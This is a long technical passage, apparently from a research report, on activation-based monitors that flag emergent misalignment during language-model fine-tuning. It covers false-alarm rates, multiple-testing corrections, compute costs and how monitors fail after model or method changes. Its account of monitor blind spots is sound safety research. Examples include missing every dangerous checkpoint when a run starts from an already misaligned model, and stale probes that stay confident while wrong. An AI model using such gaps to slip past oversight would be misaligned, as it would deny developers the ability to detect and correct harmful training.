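Kaplan's experiment can't show whether the internal reading gives early warning, because it varied the share of harmful training data and tested each model only after training. A more direct experiment would save checkpoints during a run on entirely harmful data and test each one with reasoning on and off. If the internal reading rose several checkpoints before the reasoning-on answers got worse, it would be an early warning for anyone who uses the model with reasoning on. If those answers stayed good however long training continued, the internal change would remain hidden.

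Adding reasoning to the training examples would test the first of Kaplan's explanations. If harm then appeared in answers given with reasoning on at a lower share of harmful examples, the training format would partly explain the gap. Internal readings taken at the end of the reasoning would show whether the model's state returns to normal before it answers or stays shifted even though the answer looks fine.

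An alarm is false only if the model behaves well in every setting where people will use it, so a developer's judgement that an alarm is false depends on which behaviours they test. Training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading a long way without making the model more self-interested, but with reasoning off, the same model refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original. This exploratory result came from 35 questions and needs repeating. If it holds up, some drift that looks benign on one test reflects a loss of safety that shows up on another.

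## How often would it raise a false alarm?

The best monitor raised no alarms in the 12 harmless runs of its main test, but 12 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in five. False alarms happen mainly because ordinary fine-tuning also moves a model along the monitored directions. How often that movement triggers an alarm depends on the model, the threshold and the length of the run.

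### Harmless training that moves the model a long way

The sports experiment described earlier is the cleanest test of benign drift. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on reckless answers and, separately, on safe ones. After reckless training, 7.4 to 26.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.5% after safe training. The table compares the seven-trait drift and the misalignment rate that the random forest predicted at the end of training.

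| Model | Harmless drift as a share of harmful drift | Predicted rate, harmful runs | Predicted rate, harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 72% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | 65% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral | about 36% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemma | about 31% | 16.3% | 0.6% |

The monitor flagged 2 of 216 safe checkpoints, or 0.9%. The 216 consisted of 156 from the harmless runs and 60 from the harmful runs before the model became misaligned.

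No single limit on the size of the drift could have separated harmful from harmless training in all four models. Llama drifted further in harmless training (about 0.41, relative to the length of its original activations) than the other three did in harmful training (0.23 to 0.39). Within each model, though, harmful training always produced more drift by the end, so a separate limit for each model would have separated the finished runs. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor tolerates a lot of benign drift, but not that it does so by recognising the profile of the seven readings. The two Llama runs described earlier are better evidence that the profile matters, because they drifted equally far along the main axis but differed greatly in misalignment.

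The low false positive rate also depends on the regressor. The same readings gave a rate of 3.2% with boosted trees and 24.5% with ridge regression. Ridge regression flagged every safe Mistral checkpoint, so all three harmless Mistral runs would have raised an alarm.

### Long harmless runs

Benign drift can build up over a long run. In the harmless runs described earlier, models trained on the Alpaca instructions for 626 steps. None exceeded the 6% danger line, but an alarm based only on drift along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

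The step-aware alarm treats the same drift as less suspicious if it took longer to build up. It is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that a checkpoint is dangerous:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx + ct + ex/t)))

Here x is the drift along the main axis and t is the training step. The researchers fitted a, b, c and e separately for each model, using the four calibration datasets and a long harmless run on customer-service data. At a threshold of 50%, the alarm flagged none of the Alpaca checkpoints in Llama, Mistral or Qwen, and 2.8% of them in Gemma. It also caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

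This success depends on the threshold. The table gives the share of harmless checkpoints flagged at each setting and the share of dangerous checkpoints missed in Llama. The other models had no misses at any of these settings.

| Threshold | Llama flagged | Mistral flagged | Qwen flagged | Gemma flagged | Llama missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 46.7% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 10.0% | 73.3% | 23.9% | 0% |
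| 40% | 0% | 1.1% | 25.0% | 8.9% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |

Of the thresholds tested, only 50% works well for all four models. Separate thresholds would leave more room for error in choosing them, since Llama had no errors at any tested threshold from 10 to 50%, and the other three had none from 60 to 90%. But a developer would need long, labelled runs of both kinds to find these ranges. The results also vary with the calibration run. At a threshold of 40%, Qwen's false positive rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points when the customer-service run was repeated with different seeds.

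The calibration data gave little evidence that the training step mattered. In cross-validation, drift alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.3% and the step-aware version had 81.4%. The researchers treated this as a tie and chose the step-aware version because its AUROC was higher, at 0.813 compared with 0.811. A developer using a slightly different selection rule could have ended up with an alarm that flags most of a harmless run.

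Using all seven traits increased false alarms. A logistic regression on the seven readings and the training step flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints, 47% of Qwen's and 33% of Gemma's. A random forest on the same inputs did well on three models but flagged 49% of Gemma's harmless checkpoints. The seven readings were therefore a poor choice for long runs, although they gave the most accurate monitor in short ones.

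The step-aware alarm may also be too lenient late in a run. The financial-advice data was harmful from the start, and the alarm first went off between steps 20 and 100. If harmful examples appeared only after 500 harmless steps, the new drift might fall within what the alarm allows for a run of that length. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### From checkpoints to runs

A developer will care more about how many runs raise a false alarm than about how many checkpoints do. If each checkpoint had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a run of 13 would be

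1 − 0.98¹³ = 23%

With 62 checkpoints, one every 10 steps of a 626-step run, it would be 71%.

All five false positives in the main test came from the four early alarms described earlier, in runs that later became dangerous. The 12 harmless runs supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints, so an even spread would have put about three of the five errors there. The false positive rate was zero in harmless runs and 5.3% (5 of 95) in harmful runs before they became dangerous. An alarm 10 or 20 steps before a model becomes misaligned is hardly a mistake, so the 2% figure makes this monitor look worse than it was.

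But zero alarms in 12 runs is weak evidence of a low rate. If the true chance of a false alarm is f per run, the chance of seeing none is (1 − f)¹². This falls to 5% when f is 22%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 22%. That calculation treats the 12 runs as independent, but they are four models with three seeds each. If repeats of the same model always gave the same result, there would be only four independent runs, and the true rate could be as high as 53%.

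The 12 runs were also an easy test, because they all used the number-continuation data, which hardly moved the models. In Gemma, the average activation shifted by 1.6% of its length. The 12 harmless sports runs were a harder test. If neither of the two false positives in that experiment came from a harmless run, the two sets together give zero alarms in 24 runs, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 12%. If they came from two different harmless runs, the limit is 24%.

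### When harmful runs are rare

Most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 run in 100 is harmful, and the monitor catches 98% of harmful runs and flags 5% of harmless ones. In 10,000 runs, it flags 98 of the 100 harmful runs and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 98 of the 593 alarms, about one in six, are real.

In general, if b is the share of runs that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags, then

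share of alarms that are real = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The table uses s = 98%.

| Harmless runs flagged | 1 in 10 runs harmful | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 33% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% | 2% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

For about half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the share of harmful runs. When harm is rare, lowering the false alarm rate raises the share of real alarms much more than catching the last few harmful runs does. In the 1-in-100 example, catching all harmful runs instead of 98% would raise that share only from 16.5% to 16.8%.

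Published tests understate the share of flags that would be false alarms, because so many of the runs they include are harmful. In the main test, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous, and only 5 of the monitor's 218 flags were false alarms. If only 1% of checkpoints were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

A monitor can still be useful even if only one in six of its alarms is real. An alarm raises the probability that a run is harmful from 1% to 17%, which may justify a behavioural test. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 1 in 4,700, as long as the 98% detection rate also holds for the kind of harm in question.

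### Watching many directions at once

A developer who sets a separate alarm on each direction will get more false alarms. If seven independent alarms each have a 5% chance of going off in a harmless run, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%. With seven directions in each of 32 layers, a false alarm is practically certain. Real directions overlap, so the true chances would be lower. The average run length also falls. Seven independent tests that each give a false alarm every 340 readings on average will together give one about every 49.

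Neuroscientists know this problem from a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon, which showed apparent brain activity until the researchers corrected for the number of locations tested. *Go Figure* (2025) notes that people often misremember the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, when it was meant to show that such analyses need this correction.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A total of 5% across seven directions allows 0.7% for each. The correction works however the directions are related. The threshold rises slowly as directions are added. For Gaussian readings, it is 1.64 standard deviations for one direction, 2.45 for seven and 3.95 for 1,280. The 2t/n bound for directions taken from weight changes adds up error rates in the same way.

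The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged directions that have not changed. Each direction has a p-value, which is the chance of a reading at least this extreme if nothing has changed. The procedure sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most 0.05r/K, and flags the first r directions. Suppose seven directions have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.020, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. Bonferroni flags only the first, because its limit is 0.05/7 = 0.007. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four, because the fourth p-value is below 0.05 × 4/7 = 0.029 and the later ones are above their limits.

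These corrections assume a single test at a fixed time, while a training monitor tests repeatedly. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that any monitor with a finite average run length eventually raises a false alarm if nothing ever changes. If the developer stops at that alarm, every direction flagged is a false discovery, however long the alarm took.

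Their solution is to let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. Each direction gets a detector like the betting scheme described earlier, whose value grows as evidence of a change accumulates. For K directions, at most H checkpoints and a permitted false discovery rate of q, the rule flags the r directions with the largest values, where r is the largest number for which the r-th value is at least

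KH / (qr)

With seven directions, 13 checkpoints and q = 5%, a direction that moves alone must reach 1,820. If all seven move together, each must reach only 260, the same threshold as for a single direction monitored without correction. The rule doesn't require the directions to be independent, so it can be used for traits that overlap.

The correction slows detection somewhat. After a shift of δ standard deviations, the logarithm of a detector's value grows by about δ²/2 per reading. For a shift of one standard deviation, reaching 1,820 takes about 15 readings and reaching 260 takes about 11, so a run of 13 checkpoints is too short for the first and barely long enough for the second. For a shift of three standard deviations, reaching either value takes fewer than two readings.

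A developer who only needs to know whether a run has gone wrong can combine the directions into one alarm. The best way to combine them depends on how many change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) compared six methods on 100 simulated data streams, keeping the total size of the change constant. Methods designed for a few changed streams were fastest when only one changed. A method that estimates all the shifts jointly and shrinks the estimates did better as the change spread to more streams. Harmful fine-tuning is closer to this second case because it tends to move several traits together. Nghiem and colleagues' random forest already turns the seven readings into one prediction, so it needs no correction for the number of traits.

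None of these methods prevents false alarms from benign drift, because they control only alarms that arise by chance. If harmless training moves a reading by five standard deviations, the reading will exceed both a threshold of 1.64 and one of 2.45.

### What a credible null test would need

A null test applies the whole monitor to cases where it should find nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating an interpretability method on randomised versions of the model, for example with reset weights or shuffled labels. This would show whether a monitor's directions carry real information, but measuring the false alarm rate requires models that have gone through harmless fine-tuning.

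To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 independent, harmless training runs without an alarm. To show that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299.

Using more datasets helps more than repeating seeds on the same ones. If m runs share each dataset and their results have a correlation of ρ, then N runs give about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With 20 datasets, three seeds each and a correlation of 0.8, 60 runs give only as much information as 23 independent ones. Sixty datasets with a different seed for each would be better, and would still include the variation between seeds. Kaplan found that changing the seed moved the trait readings by 2 to 22% of their full shift, while resampling the test prompts moved them by only 1 to 3%. Error bars based on prompts alone would make the readings look much more precise than they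 are.

The runs should also vary in length, as the Alpaca results show, and include tasks that change the model a lot. The developer should count alarms per run and fix the directions, regressor and threshold beforehand, because trying several versions and reporting the best one brings back the problem of multiple tests.

Someone also has to check that the harmless runs really are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews evidence that innocuous data can weaken a model's safeguards, and that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats weaken them most. In Kaplan's experiment, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice. If the developer labelled such a run harmless because its data looked innocuous, a correct alarm would count as false.

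The behavioural test needs its own null test. Kaplan asked each of 40 versions of the models every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. On self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

Published tests fall well short of these requirements. The harmless runs in Nghiem and colleagues' tests used number sequences, safe sports stories and Alpaca. Parekh's harmless controls used persona data and random tokens, on one model. A company that regularly fine-tunes models could build a much larger set of harmless runs from its past jobs, if it kept the checkpoints and the finished models passed their behavioural tests.

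## How much computation does it take?

Each measurement takes little computation, nearly all of it used to run prompts through the model. Calibration takes more, but a developer does it only once for each model. Each alarm is followed by behavioural tests, so the computation they take depends on how often alarms occur. Nghiem and colleagues divide the work in a similar way, but they list the operations at each stage without giving running times or prices. The estimates below add numbers based on stated assumptions.

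### The cost of one measurement

Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Full training takes about six, because it also has to work out how to change each weight. If the model has N parameters, the monitor reads M tokens and a training step processes T tokens, then

measurement / training step = 2NM / 6NT = M / 3T

If the 115 neutral prompts average 50 tokens each, they total 5,750 tokens. One measurement on an 8-billion-parameter model then takes 2 × 8 billion × 5,750, or about 9 × 10¹³, operations. A full training step on 4,000 tokens takes about 19 × 10¹³. LoRA steps need less computation, roughly four operations per parameter per token, because the original weights are frozen. The same measurement is therefore a larger share of the total.

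| Tokens per training step | One measurement, as a share of a full training step | Overhead when measuring every 10 steps, full fine-tuning | Overhead when measuring every 10 steps, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 48% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 16,384 | 12% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The first row is probably closest to Nghiem and colleagues' experiments. Their runs made two passes through 1,000 examples in about 125 steps, which implies 16 examples per step, or 4,000 tokens if examples average 250 tokens each.

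The number of parameters cancels in the formula, so the relative overhead is the same for a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 800 billion. Large models usually train on more tokens per step, which makes the overhead smaller. A developer can also stop the forward pass at the layer the monitor reads. In Llama 3.1 8B that is layer 14 of 32, so stopping there skips more than half the computation.

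### Forward passes against signal processing

Averaging 115 activations of width 4,096 and projecting the result onto seven directions takes about half a million operations. The forward passes take more than 100 million times as many. Dropping four of the seven traits would therefore save almost no computation at each checkpoint.

For the same reason, the activation-based monitors that Nghiem and colleagues compared all took about the same amount of computation to run, although their miss rates differed widely. Even encoding one average activation of this width with a sparse autoencoder of 2 million features would add only about 16 billion operations, as many as running one more token through the model. Training such an autoencoder takes much more computation than using it.

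Subspace trackers also need little computation. The table compares them for eight directions and activations of width 4,096. It gives only the leading term for each method, so the real operation counts are a few times higher.

| Method | Numbers stored | Operations per activation |
|---|---|---|
| PAST | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| Oja's rule and GROUSE | 33,000 | 262,000 |
| PETRELS | 262,000 | 262,000 |
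| Full covariance matrix | 17 million | 17 million |

The figures for PAST, GROUSE and PETRELS follow from formulas in *PETRELS*, and *Subspace Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (2018) gives the same order of growth for all three trackers it analyses. With Oja's rule, most of the computation goes into making the directions perpendicular again. Choudhary and colleagues do this once per batch instead of once per activation, which makes the computation for this step negligible.

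Even if the true count were three times the figure in the table, running Oja's rule on every token in all 32 layers would add 25 million operations per token, or 0.05% of the 48 billion in full training. Real programs also spend time moving data, but Luo and colleagues' tracking optimiser was only about 1% slower than Adam.

Full covariance matrices would also take little computation, roughly 2% of the training arithmetic, but for 32 layers they would occupy about 2 GB of memory, compared with 4 MB for the trackers' directions. This memory saving matters only for a continuous stream of activations. With 115 fixed prompts, a developer can run PCA using the 115 × 115 table of dot products between activations, without the covariance matrix.

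### Reading the training batch instead

Forward passes account for most of the computation, so a developer could save most of it by using the ones that training already performs. Each training step runs a batch of examples through the model, and projecting their activations onto seven directions adds about a millionth to the step's computation. The developer could then take a reading at every step instead of every tenth, as Choudhary and colleagues' tracker does.

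However, each batch contains different text, so the reading can change even if the model doesn't. Write hₖ(B) for the average reading of checkpoint k on batch B. The change since the start of training is

hₖ(Bₖ) − h₀(B₀) = [hₖ(Bₖ) − h₀(Bₖ)] + [h₀(Bₖ) − h₀(B₀)]

The first bracket is the change in the model, and the second is the difference between the two batches as the original model represents them. The second bracket is zero if the prompts are fixed.

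If batches are random samples of the same data, the differences between them only add noise to the reading. Suppose readings for single examples have a standard deviation of 1. The average over 16 examples then has a standard deviation of 0.25, which would hide a model shift of 0.1. Averaging 25 batches reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, but by then the model has trained for 25 steps. Averaging doesn't help if the data themselves change. If the developer trains on code first and medical questions later, the reading would jump when the subject changed, even if the model hadn't drifted.

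Harmful answers in the batch can also produce readings that look like drift. An activation partly represents the text the model has just processed, so a direction for harmfulness may respond to a harmful answer at the first step, before any weight has changed. That response could help a developer screen the data. Reading the activation at the last token of each question, before the answer begins, avoids this problem, but the readings still depend on the questions. Emergent misalignment also appears on subjects outside the training data, which the batches don't cover.

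A developer can remove the second bracket by running the same batch through the original model and subtracting the result. With LoRA this needs no second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices restores the original. But the method adds back a forward pass. For a 4,000-token batch, that pass takes 70% as much computation as running the fixed prompts, and for a million-token batch it takes 174 times as much.

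Alternatively, the developer can store the original model's reading for every training example before the run. For 1,000 examples of 250 tokens, this takes as much computation as 43 fixed-prompt measurements. That is more than measuring the fixed prompts at 13 checkpoints would take, but less than measuring them at each of 125 steps. Fixed prompts are the better default for measuring drift, and uncorrected batch readings are best used to decide when to take an extra measurement.

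### Generating and judging answers

A behavioural test needs the model to write answers and a judge to grade them. In Nghiem and colleagues' test, the model writes 72 answers of up to 600 tokens each at every checkpoint. The judge grades alignment and coherence in separate calls, which makes 144 calls per checkpoint.

Generating the answers takes about three times as many operations as one monitor measurement if they average 200 tokens, and about eight times as many if every answer reaches the limit. The difference in time is larger because a model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but generates an answer one token at a time, reading all its weights from memory for each token. For an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers, that is 16 GB per token. A graphics processor (GPU) that reads 960 GB per second needs at least 10 seconds to generate 600 tokens, even if it generates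 all 72 answers in parallel. The monitor's forward passes would take about one second at 100 trillion operations per second.

For a small model and short answers, generation and judging are both quick, but judging probably takes more computation. If each judge call contains 600 tokens of instructions, question and answer, the judge processes about 86,000 tokens per checkpoint, compared with 18,000 for the model under test. The judge is also usually a larger model.

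More precise tests take more computation. With 72 answers and a true misalignment rate of 6%, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 560 answers, nearly eight times as many.

### Measured running times

The best timings come from a tool that monitors capabilities rather than safety. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how often a model would answer a benchmark question correctly, using the model's activations on that question. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. For the base version of OLMo 3 7B, generating and scoring the answers took 0.78 hours per checkpoint, and the probe took 0.05 hours.

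| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Preparing the probe | Speed-up per evaluation | Evaluations needed to recover the preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.4 hours | 15.6 times | 12 |
| Instruction-tuned | 38.1 hours | 61.4 times | 11 |
| Reasoning | 114.6 hours | 231.8 times | 9 |

The probe takes only the question as input, so the speed-up grows with the length of the answers. An internal monitor could therefore save the most time in behavioural tests of reasoning models, which give long answers. Preparation also takes longer for these models, because training the probe requires generated answers. Collecting them took 112 of the 114.6 hours of preparation for the reasoning model.

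If the three minutes covered all of the roughly 17,500 test questions, each question took about 10 milliseconds. At that rate, 115 prompts would take about a second, which agrees with the estimate above.

Liu and colleagues' probe is a small neural network that takes activations from every layer as input. It ranked questions by difficulty with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for linear probes, so the probes that need the least computation aren't always accurate enough. Their probe still underestimated the damage when the researchers added noise to the model's weights. The model's true average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the predicted score fell only from 0.52 to 0.46.

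Another way to save time is to test the model on fewer questions. Over 50 evaluations, using a random 2% of them would take about as long as preparing and running the probe. The probe's estimates were more accurate overall. On the general-knowledge benchmark, for example, its error was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the small sample.

Timings for large models are missing. Liu and colleagues also tested a model with 32 billion parameters but report only accuracy, and the largest models in Nghiem and colleagues' study had 14 billion. The formula above gives an estimate of about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for a measurement on a 70-billion-parameter model, but it leaves out practical overhead such as pausing a training run that is spread over many processors.

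### Why calibration costs most

Calibration takes a lot of computation because each model needs its own set of training runs with measured behaviour, including some that make it misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues' design uses 12 runs and 156 behavioural tests per model.

The table shows the estimated computation for one 8-billion-parameter model, based on LoRA training, 250-token training examples, 200-token answers and 100-token prompts for extracting the directions.

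| Stage | Operations, in units of 10¹⁵ | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration: extracting seven directions from 2,100 prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Calibration: training 12 runs | 192 | 0 |
| Calibration: measuring activations at 156 checkpoints | 14 | 0 |
| Calibration: testing behaviour at 156 checkpoints | 45 | 22,464 |
| Each later run: training | 16 | 0 |
| Each later run: measuring activations at 13 checkpoints | 1.2 | 0 |
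| Each later run: testing behaviour at all 13 checkpoints, for comparison | 3.7 | 1,872 |

Calibration takes about as much computation as training 16 ordinary runs. If the monitor replaces behavioural tests at every checkpoint, it saves about 2.5 units of computation per run, so the developer breaks even after about 100 runs. If only judge calls are counted, the break-even point is 12 runs. The true figure lies between the two and depends on the price of judge calls.

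These totals leave out some of the work. To choose which layer to read, Nghiem and colleagues generated 1,120 steered answers for each candidate layer, as many as 15 or 16 checkpoint tests require. They also had to adjust the learning rate for some models and datasets to keep the answers coherent. The 59 harmless runs needed to show a false-alarm rate below 5% would take nearly five times as much computation as the calibration, unless the developer already has suitable runs.

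The expense of calibration is easiest to justify for a company that fine-tunes the same model many times. Spread over 10,000 runs, it adds less than 0.2% to the cost of each run. A developer who trains a model only once would do better to spend the money on behavioural tests. Developers may also have to calibrate again after changing the model or training method.

Following up alarms takes relatively little computation if harmful runs are rare. In the earlier example, where 1 run in 100 was harmful and the monitor flagged 5% of harmless runs, 593 of 10,000 runs raised an alarm. Testing each of these runs with 720 answers, ten times the usual number, would take about 430,000 answers. Testing every checkpoint of every run with the usual 72 answers would take 9.4 million.

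Many developers would test only the finished model, which takes 720,000 answers for the same 10,000 runs. The monitor needs fewer judge calls than this, but its 13 measurements take about four times as many operations as generating answers for one final test. Frequent measurement is worth the extra computation mainly when a developer would act on an alarm before the run ends, or needs to know which checkpoint to go back to.

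## Does the monitor still work after the model or the training method changes?

The monitor only partly works after the model or the training method changes. Developers keep changing both, so the monitored model becomes less and less like the one used for calibration. After most of the changes researchers have tested, the monitor still ranks dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well, but its threshold is often wrong. The monitor is no longer useful if the model was already misaligned when the run began.

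The table shows how Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait monitor performed after three kinds of change, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Change since calibration | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| LoRA to full fine-tuning | 21.7% | 0% | 0.931 |
| New model: Phi-4 14B | 0% | 7.4% | 0.992 |
| New model: Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0% | 0.832 |
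| Qwen 2.5 14B, after recalibration | 16.4% | 0% | 0.930 |
| Misaligned starting model | 100% | 0% | – |
| Misaligned starting model, after recalibration | 0% | 100% | – |

### From LoRA to full fine-tuning

Nghiem and colleagues took monitors calibrated on LoRA runs and applied them unchanged to 36 full fine-tuning runs of the same four models. The monitors missed 83 of 382 dangerous checkpoints, some of them far over the 6% threshold. Thirty of the misses came from Qwen runs on financial advice, where about 32% of answers were misaligned by the end of training. Another 31 came from the number-continuation data, which had been harmless under LoRA but pushed Llama to an average of 9% under full fine-tuning.

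Full fine-tuning and LoRA produced shifts in almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.98 on the harmful-advice datasets. But the monitor predicted too little misalignment under full fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues link this to the faster drift of full fine-tuning, described earlier. However, this monitor doesn't use the step number, so speed alone can't explain the errors. The same seven readings must correspond to more misalignment under full fine-tuning than under LoRA.

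Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut misses to 8.9% and flagged only 2.6% of safe checkpoints. But the researchers found that threshold using checkpoints they already knew to be safe or unsafe. To find it, a developer would need some full fine-tuning runs with measured behaviour.

### To a larger model

Trait directions from one model can't be used in another with wider activations, so each 14-billion-parameter model needed its own seven directions. Only the regressor, fitted on the four smaller models, was reused. It worked on Phi-4 but missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints in Qwen 2.5 14B.

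Having a related model in the calibration set did not predict whether the monitor would transfer. The calibration models included a smaller Qwen 2.5 and nothing related to Phi-4, yet the monitor worked on Phi-4 and raised no alerts on the larger Qwen. A developer who had tested only Phi-4 might have concluded that the monitor transfers to larger models and missed the failure on Qwen.

A better threshold would have helped the Qwen monitor only partly, since it still missed 38% of dangerous checkpoints at the best threshold. Ridge regression, the worst regressor in the main test, transferred much better, missing 34.5% at the original threshold with an AUROC of 0.936. This may be because a linear model can extend the overall trend to unfamiliar readings, while a random forest can't. Refitting the random forest on Qwen 14B's own calibration runs worked best, but that requires repeating the calibration.

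### To a model that is already misaligned

In the hardest test, the fine-tuning runs started from a model that was already misaligned. The monitor calibrated on clean models never raised an alarm in nine held-out runs at any threshold from 5 to 30%.

This may be because the monitor measures changes since the start of the run, so its readings begin at zero whatever the starting model is like. Suppose a clean model's average projection on the honesty direction is 10 and a misaligned version's is 6. If further training lowers the misaligned version's average to 5.5, the monitor shows a change of −0.5, which looks like harmless drift, whereas the change measured from the clean model would be −4.5.

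After recalibration on runs from the misaligned model, the monitor went from raising no alarms to flagging every checkpoint, safe or dangerous, with the danger threshold at 5, 10 or 15%. In this test, the same threshold defined both the alarm and which checkpoints counted as dangerous. The monitor began to separate safe from dangerous checkpoints only at around 22%, where it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. The confidence intervals were wide, at 0 to 53% and 2 to 31%. A threshold that high would also count a model as safe if it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time.

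This result matters more than the others for a model that is updated repeatedly. If the developer measures each update from the previous release, a harmful update that the monitor misses becomes the baseline for the next one. Later updates then look normal, and the monitor can't correct the earlier miss. The natural remedy is to measure from the last model known to be sound, but nobody appears to have tested whether that works in these runs.

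### Reinforcement learning

Nghiem and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning as an open question. This is a large gap because developers commonly use reinforcement learning in later stages of training.

The closest evidence concerns a simpler kind of probe. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used public checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, added some distracting text, and then asked for the task of one name. The probe read the correct task from the model's activations. Because it tracked information stated in the prompt, the results are not direct evidence about honesty, sycophancy or any other safety trait.

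The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over training. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the drop. In Duan's tests of LoRA-style updates, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the drop.

The rest of the loss might mean that the model represented the assignments less clearly. The accuracy of its own answers also fell, from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps on prompts with ten assignments. But a refitted probe showed no trend in another measurement from the same paper, and all of these results come from a single training run, so the size of the remaining loss is uncertain.

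The setting was also severe, because the reference was a base model. In OLMo 2 7B, which had gone through the usual training stages, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, then stayed level through preference training and reinforcement learning. A probe fitted after supervised fine-tuning may therefore stay accurate for longer. Someone still has to test trait monitors by calibrating them on supervised runs, applying them to reinforcement-learning runs, and measuring behaviour at each checkpoint.

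### Stale probes give little warning

Duan provides the broadest test of which updates degrade a frozen probe's performance. Compressing a model's weights did little harm. Of 840 comparisons between a probe's score before and after compression, 1.9% showed a loss of at least 0.05 AUROC, and no probe fell below 0.70. After LoRA, 43% showed a loss that large, and 14% fell below 0.70. After QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a compressed model, 54% showed a loss that large.

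What a probe was trained to detect mattered as much as the type of update. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% of harmfulness probes and 8% of probes that distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones with alarming wording. The last figure fits Tsatsos's finding that frozen probes on the same kind of prompt kept working after sizeable rotations.

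AUROC understates how much worse the probes perform in practice. The median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful requests it caught fell by 10 percentage points. Operators who can tolerate few false alarms need a low false positive rate, where small changes in the scores matter most.

A probe's confidence is a poor indicator of whether it still works after the model changes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from Qwen activations, then perturbed the activations to simulate a model update. AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.80 for 72% of the wrong predictions.

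A linear classifier assigns high confidence to any activation far from its decision boundary, and drift can move an activation far onto the wrong side. Average confidence can therefore stay high while the predictions are useless, and only labelled test cases will reveal the problem.

The experiment is much weaker evidence on how small a change can break a classifier. Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance as about 1 degree, but they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. That noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when every activation moved by the same small vector. Such a move changes all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and should barely affect AUROC, which suggests an error somewhere in the experiment. The experiment also used independent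 noise instead of a real update. Independent noise moves each prompt's activations differently, whereas fine-tuning tends to move similar prompts together.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

If the model still represents the distinction, a developer can try to translate the new activations into the old coordinates. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map A from the new activations h′ to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to Ah′. Of 216 combinations of probe and update, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired them all. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient criterion, but the typical repair was close to complete. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made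 the probes worse.

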